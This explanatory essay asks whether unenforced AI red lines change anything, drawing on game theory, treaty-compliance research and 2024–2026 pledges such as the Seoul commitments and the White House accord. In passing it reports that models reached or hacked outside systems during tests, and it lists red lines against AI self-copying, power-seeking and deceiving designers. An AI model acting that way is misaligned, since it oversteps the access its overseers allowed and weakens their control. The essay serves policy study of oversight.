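# Are international AI red lines cheap talk if nobody enforces them?

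## AI red lines and what it means for one to be unenforced

An AI red line is a specific prohibition on a use of artificial intelligence or a behavior of an AI system that its supporters consider unacceptable in all circumstances. Governments, scientists and companies have all drawn some. In 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states opposed using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behavior). In 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and sixteen AI companies promised to withhold any model whose risks they could not reduce to a tolerable level. Nobody has the power to inspect whether these governments and companies keep their promises, and there is no set penalty for breaking them. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such promises can restrain anyone.

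Some red lines limit how people use AI, while others limit how AI systems behave. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, illustrates both with surveillance. The European Union limits use by restricting how people may apply AI tools to video surveillance, even though the software may be able to do the job. A rule that an AI agent must never spy on anyone through a webcam, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request, limits behavior and requires the developer to build a system that won't do it.

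The difference between limits on use and limits on behavior matters for enforcement. Authorities mostly police human conduct by punishing violations after the fact, and in the World Economic Forum article, limits on use would work that way. Limits on behavior would also require checks before release, such as licensing or a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe for a given purpose). A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives the reason: fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter an outcome in which people have irreversibly lost control of a system. Without penalties, then, a limit on use depends on the user's goodwill, while a limit on behavior without testing depends on what a developer believes about a system it may not understand very well.

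### Legal force, precision, verification and sanctions

In everyday argument "nonbinding," "vague" and "toothless" tend to run together. They are separate defects, and a text can have one without the others.

A text is nonbinding if it creates no legal obligation, so a government or company that ignores it breaks no law. Precision is how exactly the wording settles what the ban covers. Verification is any means by which one party can check whether another is complying. A sanction is a loss that someone deliberately imposes on a party for breaking a rule, such as a fine or a boycott. An accident that ruins a careless company is not a sanction, because nobody imposed it as a punishment. A red line is unenforced when it has neither verification nor sanctions.

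A binding treaty can be unenforced. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, legally bans its parties from having biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is equally binding and does have an inspectorate. According to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition to governments launched in 2025, that inspectorate has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 metric tonnes of declared stockpiles.

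Red lines can be hard to define precisely. The OECD.AI article notes that a proposed ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems might cover a persuasive answer to a user's question, or a request for more computing power in pursuit of a harmless goal set by the user. A ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval is easier to apply, since copying is an identifiable act. For hard cases, the article proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Some grey areas are difficult to narrow. The World Economic Forum article proposes that AI systems never give advice on weapons of mass destruction, but concedes that effective advice is difficult to define because it depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge.

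An inspector cannot test compliance with a red line unless it is precise. Verification may still fail when the line is precise, and for limits on behavior the obstacle is as much scientific as diplomatic. According to the OECD.AI piece, developers of today's large language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay behind a given line. The models' inner workings are opaque, and people keep finding "jailbreaks," prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Tests that measure an average error rate are a poor guide to whether a model will stay behind the line when someone is searching for a prompt that makes it cross.

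Five texts come up again and again in discussions of AI red lines, and they differ on all four properties.

The oldest is UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the member states rejected the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance but did not define either term.

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, and drew five lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they held that no AI system should:

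- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

They also proposed ways for governments to enforce these lines. Developers would register large models and training runs with their own governments and would have to show that their systems don't cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The signers had no authority to put these proposals into effect.

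Companies made the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had sixteen signers at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai; the number later rose to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Strictly speaking, this is a promise to draw red lines, since each company picks its own. The signers call the commitments voluntary. They also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in checking their adherence, "if at all," which leaves a company free to involve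 no outsiders.

In the shortest of the five, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not spell out what control requires once software has sorted the intelligence and recommended a response. Experts at a closed London session in December 2025 saw the same difficulty in military AI generally. They thought it would always be hard to verify whether a human was deciding or merely rubber-stamping a model's suggestion, according to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report by The Future Society, the nonprofit that ran the meeting.

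Article 5 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, is law throughout the European Union. It bans practices that include social scoring, subliminal manipulation and some kinds of real-time biometric identification.

| Text | Legal force | Precision | Verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Nonbinding | Low: two practices, neither defined | States report on themselves | None |
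| Beijing scientists' statement, March 2024 | None: private signers | Mixed: clear on self-copying, loose on power-seeking | Proposed only | Proposed only |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Nonbinding | Varies: each company sets its own thresholds | Companies report on themselves | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Nonbinding | One plain principle, "control" undefined | None | None |
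| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding | High: defined practices with listed exceptions | National supervisory authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a company |

Self-reporting is a borderline case. Outsiders can tell from a company's safety framework whether it was published on time and whether its thresholds have changed since the last edition, but not whether a model in the company's data center has crossed a threshold. Under the definition above, this is not verification, so the first four texts all count as unenforced.

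The EU's example shows that legislators can give an AI prohibition all four properties, at least within one jurisdiction. But the OECD.AI piece classes the Act's bans as limits on use. The limits on AI behavior in the table come from the scientists in Beijing and the companies in Seoul, and nobody outside the companies enforces them.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched on September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two nonprofits run it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. It opened with more than 200 prominent signatories and by mid-2026 had more than 300, along with over 90 organizations. Fifteen of the individuals have won a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and eleven are former heads of state or ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton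 and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

Support from inside the industry came mostly from individuals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the Call, but neither company is listed as a signatory. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, did sign as an organization.

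The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 that would be operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms." They did not specify the lines. The organizers offer examples, such as bans on giving AI nuclear launch authority and on systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control, and say that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions.

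The organizers have been more specific about enforcement. They want a treaty so that companies cannot simply choose the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An independent technical body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance across borders. Their timetable is less demanding than the headline. By the end of 2026, they suggest either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement opening them. Either way, enforcement would begin some years later.

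The Call's backers do not think declarations are enough. In the London session, many of the 76 participants warned that red lines could be "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. The Future Society, one of the Call's organizers, published the warning. Campaigners and skeptics agree that enforcement is needed but disagree about what a red line is worth without it. This disagreement matters in practice because the organizers' own timetable has several years of unenforced promises before enforcement begins.

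### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, less than a month before the Call's deadline, governments had no such agreement. They had engaged in a good deal of diplomacy that autumn, but much of it consisted of officials asking one another for rules.

On September 7, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Two weeks later, a group of national leaders issued their own appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They cited recent cases of capable AI systems getting around the safeguards in tests. Stanciuc reported that 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal and wanted mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body (*Dutch government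 publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

Governments came closest to a joint commitment in Paris on November 9. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), nine heads of state or government and nine companies promised to work toward a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results and share warnings about serious incidents. The developers among them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, during training and internal use as well as after release. Some of these measures would help with verification if carried out. But the signers did not rule out any use or behavior of AI, and neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, that CeSIA had complained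 that the document lacked teeth.

After a summit in September, Washington and Beijing both confirmed that they would open a channel between them for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House did not specify what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

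In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and came closer to an actual red line. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview, first as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and then as a bar on autonomy in "major military actions." A drone that picks its own target on an ordinary day of fighting would violate the first limit but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

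Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed on November 21 to more talks but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Days later, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft excludes military AI and that the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. The UN secretary-general was asking countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That timeline would run well past the Call's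 deadline.

### Six answers

Most international AI red lines are currently unenforced, and there are six main views of their value. Skeptics regard them as cheap talk, the game theorist's term for a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked, and expect them to leave conduct unchanged. Harsher critics think they do damage, because a company or government can gain a reputation for safety from them while carrying on as before or quietly narrowing what they forbid. Some legal scholars disagree with both groups, arguing that a prohibition can change behavior through what it expresses, even with no penalty behind it. Students of international norms add that a declaration can gain influence over time, as more states adopt it because others have. Others point to self-interest, since a developer who believes that crossing a line would end in catastrophe already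 has a reason not to cross it. Finally, some see nonbinding limits as first drafts that legislators later copy into domestic law and back with penalties.

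## The case that an unenforced promise changes nothing

The skeptics' case starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Suppose two AI developers have promised not to build systems that improve themselves without human approval, and each must decide whether to keep the promise without seeing what the other is doing. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cross the line, they race each other and each gets 1. If only one crosses, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

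| | B holds back | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A crosses** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 4 by crossing the red line and 3 by holding back. If B crosses, A gets 1 by crossing and 0 by holding back. Crossing is better for A by one point either way, and the same is true for B. So both cross and get 1 each, but if both had held back, each would have gotten 3.

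Talking beforehand doesn't help. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a promise self-committing if its maker would want to keep it once the other side believed it. A's promise to hold back isn't self-committing, because if B believes it and holds back, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. They call a promise self-signaling if its maker would want it believed only if it were true. A's promise isn't self-signaling either, because A gains from B's restraint whatever A intends to do. A developer that plans to cross therefore has reason to make the same promise as an honest one, so B learns nothing from it. Even if B did believe A, B would do better by crossing.

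These payoffs are assumptions. A developer that expected to be among the victims of a catastrophe would not value crossing alone at 4. The developers might also face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until it sees the other cross, and from then on always crosses. A developer that crosses first gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses two points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It will hold back if a point in the next round is worth at least a third as much to it as a point now. But this works only if each developer can detect the other's violations and is ready to retaliate. These conditions amount to verification and a sanction, even if no treaty provides for either, so repetition doesn't make a promise effective if it has neither.

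### When people can believe cheap talk

Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can still sometimes be believed. In their main example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill and asks an applicant how able she is. If able people would be bored in the easy job and less able people would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, the employer learns nothing from her answer.

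Talk also works when people mainly want to coordinate. If a woman hopes to eat with a colleague and tells him which restaurant she is going to, she has no reason to lie, because a lie would send him to the wrong place. Once he believes her, she also has a reason to go where she said she would. Some AI diplomacy is like this. Neither the US nor China gains by misleading the other about which office will answer the phone after an AI incident.

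Many red lines probably fall somewhere between the restaurant and the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this middle ground with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who each choose between stag and rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. The promise is self-committing, because if she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word and getting 9 rather than 8. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if she secretly plans to catch rabbits, she would like Calliope to hunt stag so that she gets 8 rather than 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should therefore learn nothing from the promise. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

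Outsiders cannot easily tell which game AI developers are playing. In early 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of its safety policy in which it promised only to match competitors' efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to The Next Web. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might say that, but so might one that would gladly hold back if the others did.

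Even in the prisoner's dilemma, some evidence counts against the strict skeptic. Farrell and Rabin note that when people play it for moderate stakes, they tend to behave as if they want to cooperate so long as the other player does. Antitrust law also discourages competitors from discussing prices with one another, which would make little sense if talk alone never led to collusion. A skeptic can reply that the stakes in frontier AI are higher and that governments differ from volunteers in an experiment. That seems to me a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that talk can never matter.

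### Reports on one's own compliance

A red line also invites claims about the present, such as a developer's assurance that its latest model is safely behind the line. Under most unenforced texts, the parties report on themselves. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from an informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the standard example, which fits a developer reporting to a regulator quite well.

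The developer knows its safety margin, a number *t* that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (far over the line) and 1 (well behind it). The regulator hears the developer's report and decides how much freedom to allow, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants that amount to equal *t*, while the developer wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is a bias known to both. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its ideal.

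An exact report isn't credible. If the regulator believed every report, a developer with a margin of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. The regulator could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the developer would add another 0.1.

A rough report can survive. Suppose the developer says only whether its margin is below or above some cutoff *c*. After "below," the regulator's best guess is the midpoint of the lower range, *c*/2. After "above," it is the midpoint of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal decision, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between those guesses:

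*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the regulator allows 0.15 if the developer reports "below" and 0.65 if it reports "above." A developer whose margin is 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports "below." It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but its only other option is to report "above," which would allow it too much. A developer with a real stake in avoiding accidents doesn't want that much freedom for a model it knows to be risky.

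No more detailed report is credible at this bias, because even a three-way report (low, medium or high) requires a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. The cutoff falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or higher, every developer would say "above," so the regulator learns nothing.

A developer's reassurance is less informative than its admission of trouble. At a bias of 0.1, the reassuring report, "above 0.3", covers 70% of the range, so a developer just above 0.3 gives the same report as one far above it. At a bias of 0.2, the reassuring report covers 90%. Some of the vagueness in company safety statements may therefore come from incentives rather than careless drafting, and demanding more exact wording would not make the statements more believable.

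For governments, the bias may often be too large for any report to be credible. A state that has secretly handed targeting decisions to software wants its rival to believe that humans are in charge, and so does a state that has kept its word. But the model leaves out the possibility that someone later exposes a false report. Where exposure is likely and damaging, lying is risky and the report is no longer cheap talk.

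### High compliance with undemanding agreements

The obvious objection to this theory is that governments keep most of their treaties, even though few treaties have serious penalties. By the mid-1990s, a school of scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes had used that record to argue that violations mostly come from ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody can control. They therefore recommended that governments respond with transparency, technical help and better ways to settle disputes, and rely less on punishment.

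In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept most of the evidence that governments comply with treaties, but not the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can also choose easier commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

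The board member failed to measure difficulty. Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its "depth of cooperation," meaning how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits as the agreement gets deeper. Starting from tariffs of 100%, a treaty that cuts them by 5% holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

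The arms control record fits this account fairly well. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Neither government had to change its plans much to comply. Governments violated the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s more, and it required more of them. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

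Oil tankers are the most useful comparison for AI because regulators changed their method partway through. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could check the tanks in port, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Detention looks at least as important to this success as transparency, which the scholars whom Downs and colleagues were criticizing had credited for it.

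Some arms treaties are awkward for the skeptic too. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, reduced conventional forces in Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40% were deep, and Downs and colleagues concede that they had no provisions for enforcement. They answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how much the treaties added. All three also allowed on-site inspections, which most AI red lines do not. Downs and colleagues also think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, a broader concession that is harder to explain away. But they doubt that policymakers know how to bring such changes about on purpose.

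Compliance alone is weak evidence that an AI red line has changed anyone's behavior. If neither the American nor the Chinese military ever planned to let software decide on a nuclear launch, both can honor the 2024 statement without having changed anything because of it. This is a selection effect, in which a rule seems to work because its signatories already meant to comply. Researchers have tried to measure the effect statistically for other treaties. However, the possibility of a selection effect doesn't show that a rule had no influence.

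### What makes a promise costly

If the problem is that parties risk nothing by making a promise, one remedy is to use costly signals, which are statements or acts that would leave a party worse off if it did not mean them. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts these signals into four kinds and gives examples from AI.

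| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over a period of time | None | Continuing verification; tracking how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investments in models that are easier to interpret |

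The two developers from the start of the section show why the differences matter. Suppose a developer that breaks the promise loses *p* points through lost customers or public anger. Crossing then scores 4 − *p* if the other holds back and 1 − *p* if the other crosses. If *p* is greater than 1, holding back is better in both cases, and the dilemma is gone. Suppose instead that each developer spends a point on a testing laboratory when it signs. Every number in the table falls by one, so crossing is still better by one point.

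A sunk cost can therefore work only by revealing who is sincere, so it must deter the insincere from paying it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a study of threats between states, finds that a costly signal must be expensive enough to discourage imitation unless the state has committed in advance to how it will signal. The study also finds that audience costs, the damage leaders suffer when they go back on their public word, work better than spending money if they can be made large enough. If they can't, committing in advance to how the money will be spent works better.

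*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the four kinds of cost to the especially hard question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. The paper describes private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. Public promises put a government's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

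Sunk and installment costs are even less effective here. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready to act, so it would accept any of these costs that a restrained government would. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

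Even that might not be enough, because AI could increase the payoff for crossing alone. If that payoff rises from 4 to 40, the penalty needed to deter crossing rises from just over 1 to just over 37. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which today's leaders may be sincere but their successors may not be. They are less pessimistic about more realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether such superiority is possible or whether Washington would abuse it. A rival might then need only enough reassurance not to start a war, and several weak signals together might provide it.

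### Costs that need no treaty body

Damage to reputation is the easiest penalty to attach to an AI declaration. A president or chief executive can make a promise publicly and in person, and word it so that a violation would be obvious. Customers or voters who punish a broken promise are imposing a sanction, so a declaration that carries this risk is, strictly speaking, partly enforced. The theory of cheap talk applies only to promises that can be broken without penalty, and it can't show how many AI red lines are of that kind.

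The public also has to find out when a company breaks a promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates whistleblower programs and staff interviews as likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. A company could protect whistleblowers without waiting for a treaty, which would make its other promises harder to break unnoticed.

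Sometimes a company shows how serious it is about a red line by what it gives up to keep it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American firm, according to The Next Web. A company that had set those limits only for show would have had a strong reason to give way. The episode is better evidence of sincerity than the original promise was, but it concerns two limits on use and is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a limit on its own research.

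Companies can also pay for outside audits, an installment cost that may provide some verification too. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" commitment with the White House that centers on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. How much the audits cost the companies depends on who decides what the auditors examine. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

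These measures leave a large gap when the governments are rivals. A government can open the data centers it has declared, but its rival will still wonder whether it has others. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret facilities might require fairly invasive tracking of computing power inside the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a coalition led by Washington and Beijing, makes verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without new technology, if governments let them in.

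## The case that unenforced red lines do harm through safety-washing and reinterpretation

Some critics think AI red lines that nobody enforces can do harm, which goes further than the skeptics' claim that they change nothing. A company that signs one may gain a reputation for caution without becoming more cautious. Lawmakers and voters who find the signature reassuring may stop pressing for rules with penalties. If the wording is loose, each signer can also decide later what it promised.

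The view that unenforced red lines do harm assumes that some people trust them more than they should, or that politicians who know better find them a convenient excuse. The skeptic's view doesn't need this assumption. In the theory of cheap talk, listeners know when a speaker has nothing to lose and discount the message accordingly, so a pledge that everyone discounts can't fool anyone. The dispute is therefore largely about how audiences react to pledges.

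### From ethics washing to safety-washing

This complaint predates the current wave of AI pledges, and an early version concerned red lines themselves. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, worked with the machine learning researcher Urs Bergmann on a list of things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, including autonomous killing and social scoring by governments. According to Metzinger's April 2019 article in *Der Tagesspiegel*, the group's chairman, formerly of Nokia, asked whether the two could drop the word "non-negotiable." Industry representatives then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this "ethics washing," after greenwashing, and argued that companies were cultivating ethical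 debate to delay or prevent laws. The EU did later ban social scoring, so the delay was not permanent.

The term "safety-washing" expresses the same suspicion about AI developers. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, uses the word in a narrow technical sense, to mean presenting general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. In arguments about red lines, it usually has the broader meaning of gaining a reputation for safety from commitments that do not change conduct. Under this broader definition, a company can safety-wash without meaning to. Its executives may sincerely believe in a pledge that requires nothing new of them, and the public may still give them credit for it.

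### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

The pledge critics now cite most often is American, but it has the same design as many international ones. On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump signed a safety accord with six technology executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he had that day ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence." The document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and has one page of text and one of signatures.

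The signers agreed on four "layers of controls and audits," which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in turn:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
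2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they said that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense, and that they would carry them out even if no one required them to.

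The clause on hacking is the nearest thing in the accord to a red line, and it clearly grew out of recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The accord is weaker in one respect than the commitments that five of the six companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, because none of its four layers requires a company to withhold a model, whatever an auditor finds.

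No one announced a penalty for ignoring the accord, either. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He did promise some supervision. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he mentioned a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort and an overseer he would choose after consulting the industry.

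Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch people misusing AI. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it is probably the agency best placed to bring a legal case over a broken public promise.

Supporters defended the accord in two different ways. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start, which leaves room for law later. Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed more satisfied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Sacks also argued that existing laws would punish a company that neglected safety. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary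 AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Most of the critics did not object to the four steps themselves. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. The Atlantic Council commentary *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord needed binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubted that the risks would fall without legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

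The same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A defender of the accord can point out that its second and fourth layers address this failure by strengthening the internal team and giving it a route to the board. But if executives brushed the team aside again, the accord would give nobody outside the company the power to respond.

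### Credit at the moment of signing

Fear of a damaged reputation may hold a company to its promise, but critics of safety-washing point out that the company's reputation benefits first, when it makes the promise. Suppose a company that doesn't intend to change its conduct gains goodwill worth 1 point by signing a pledge, and loses 3 points if outsiders later discover that it ignored the pledge. On average, it gains by signing as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why critics care so much about audits, which raise the chance of discovery. Trump, defending self-policing, told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex.

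The companies had reason to want public goodwill that September. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the accord, three-quarters of Americans thought AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their shareholders. The survey also suggests that safety-washing has limits, since two years of earlier pledges had evidently not persuaded most of the public.

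It is too early to know how the accord's signers will behave, but researchers have examined the results of an earlier pledge more fully. In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a promise to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their eight commitments included building tools to detect such content, assessing their models for election risks and being open with the public about their work. A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

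The companies had three chances to report on their progress. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to them in May 2024. Fewer than half submitted an update for the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three rounds, the companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, reported all three times.

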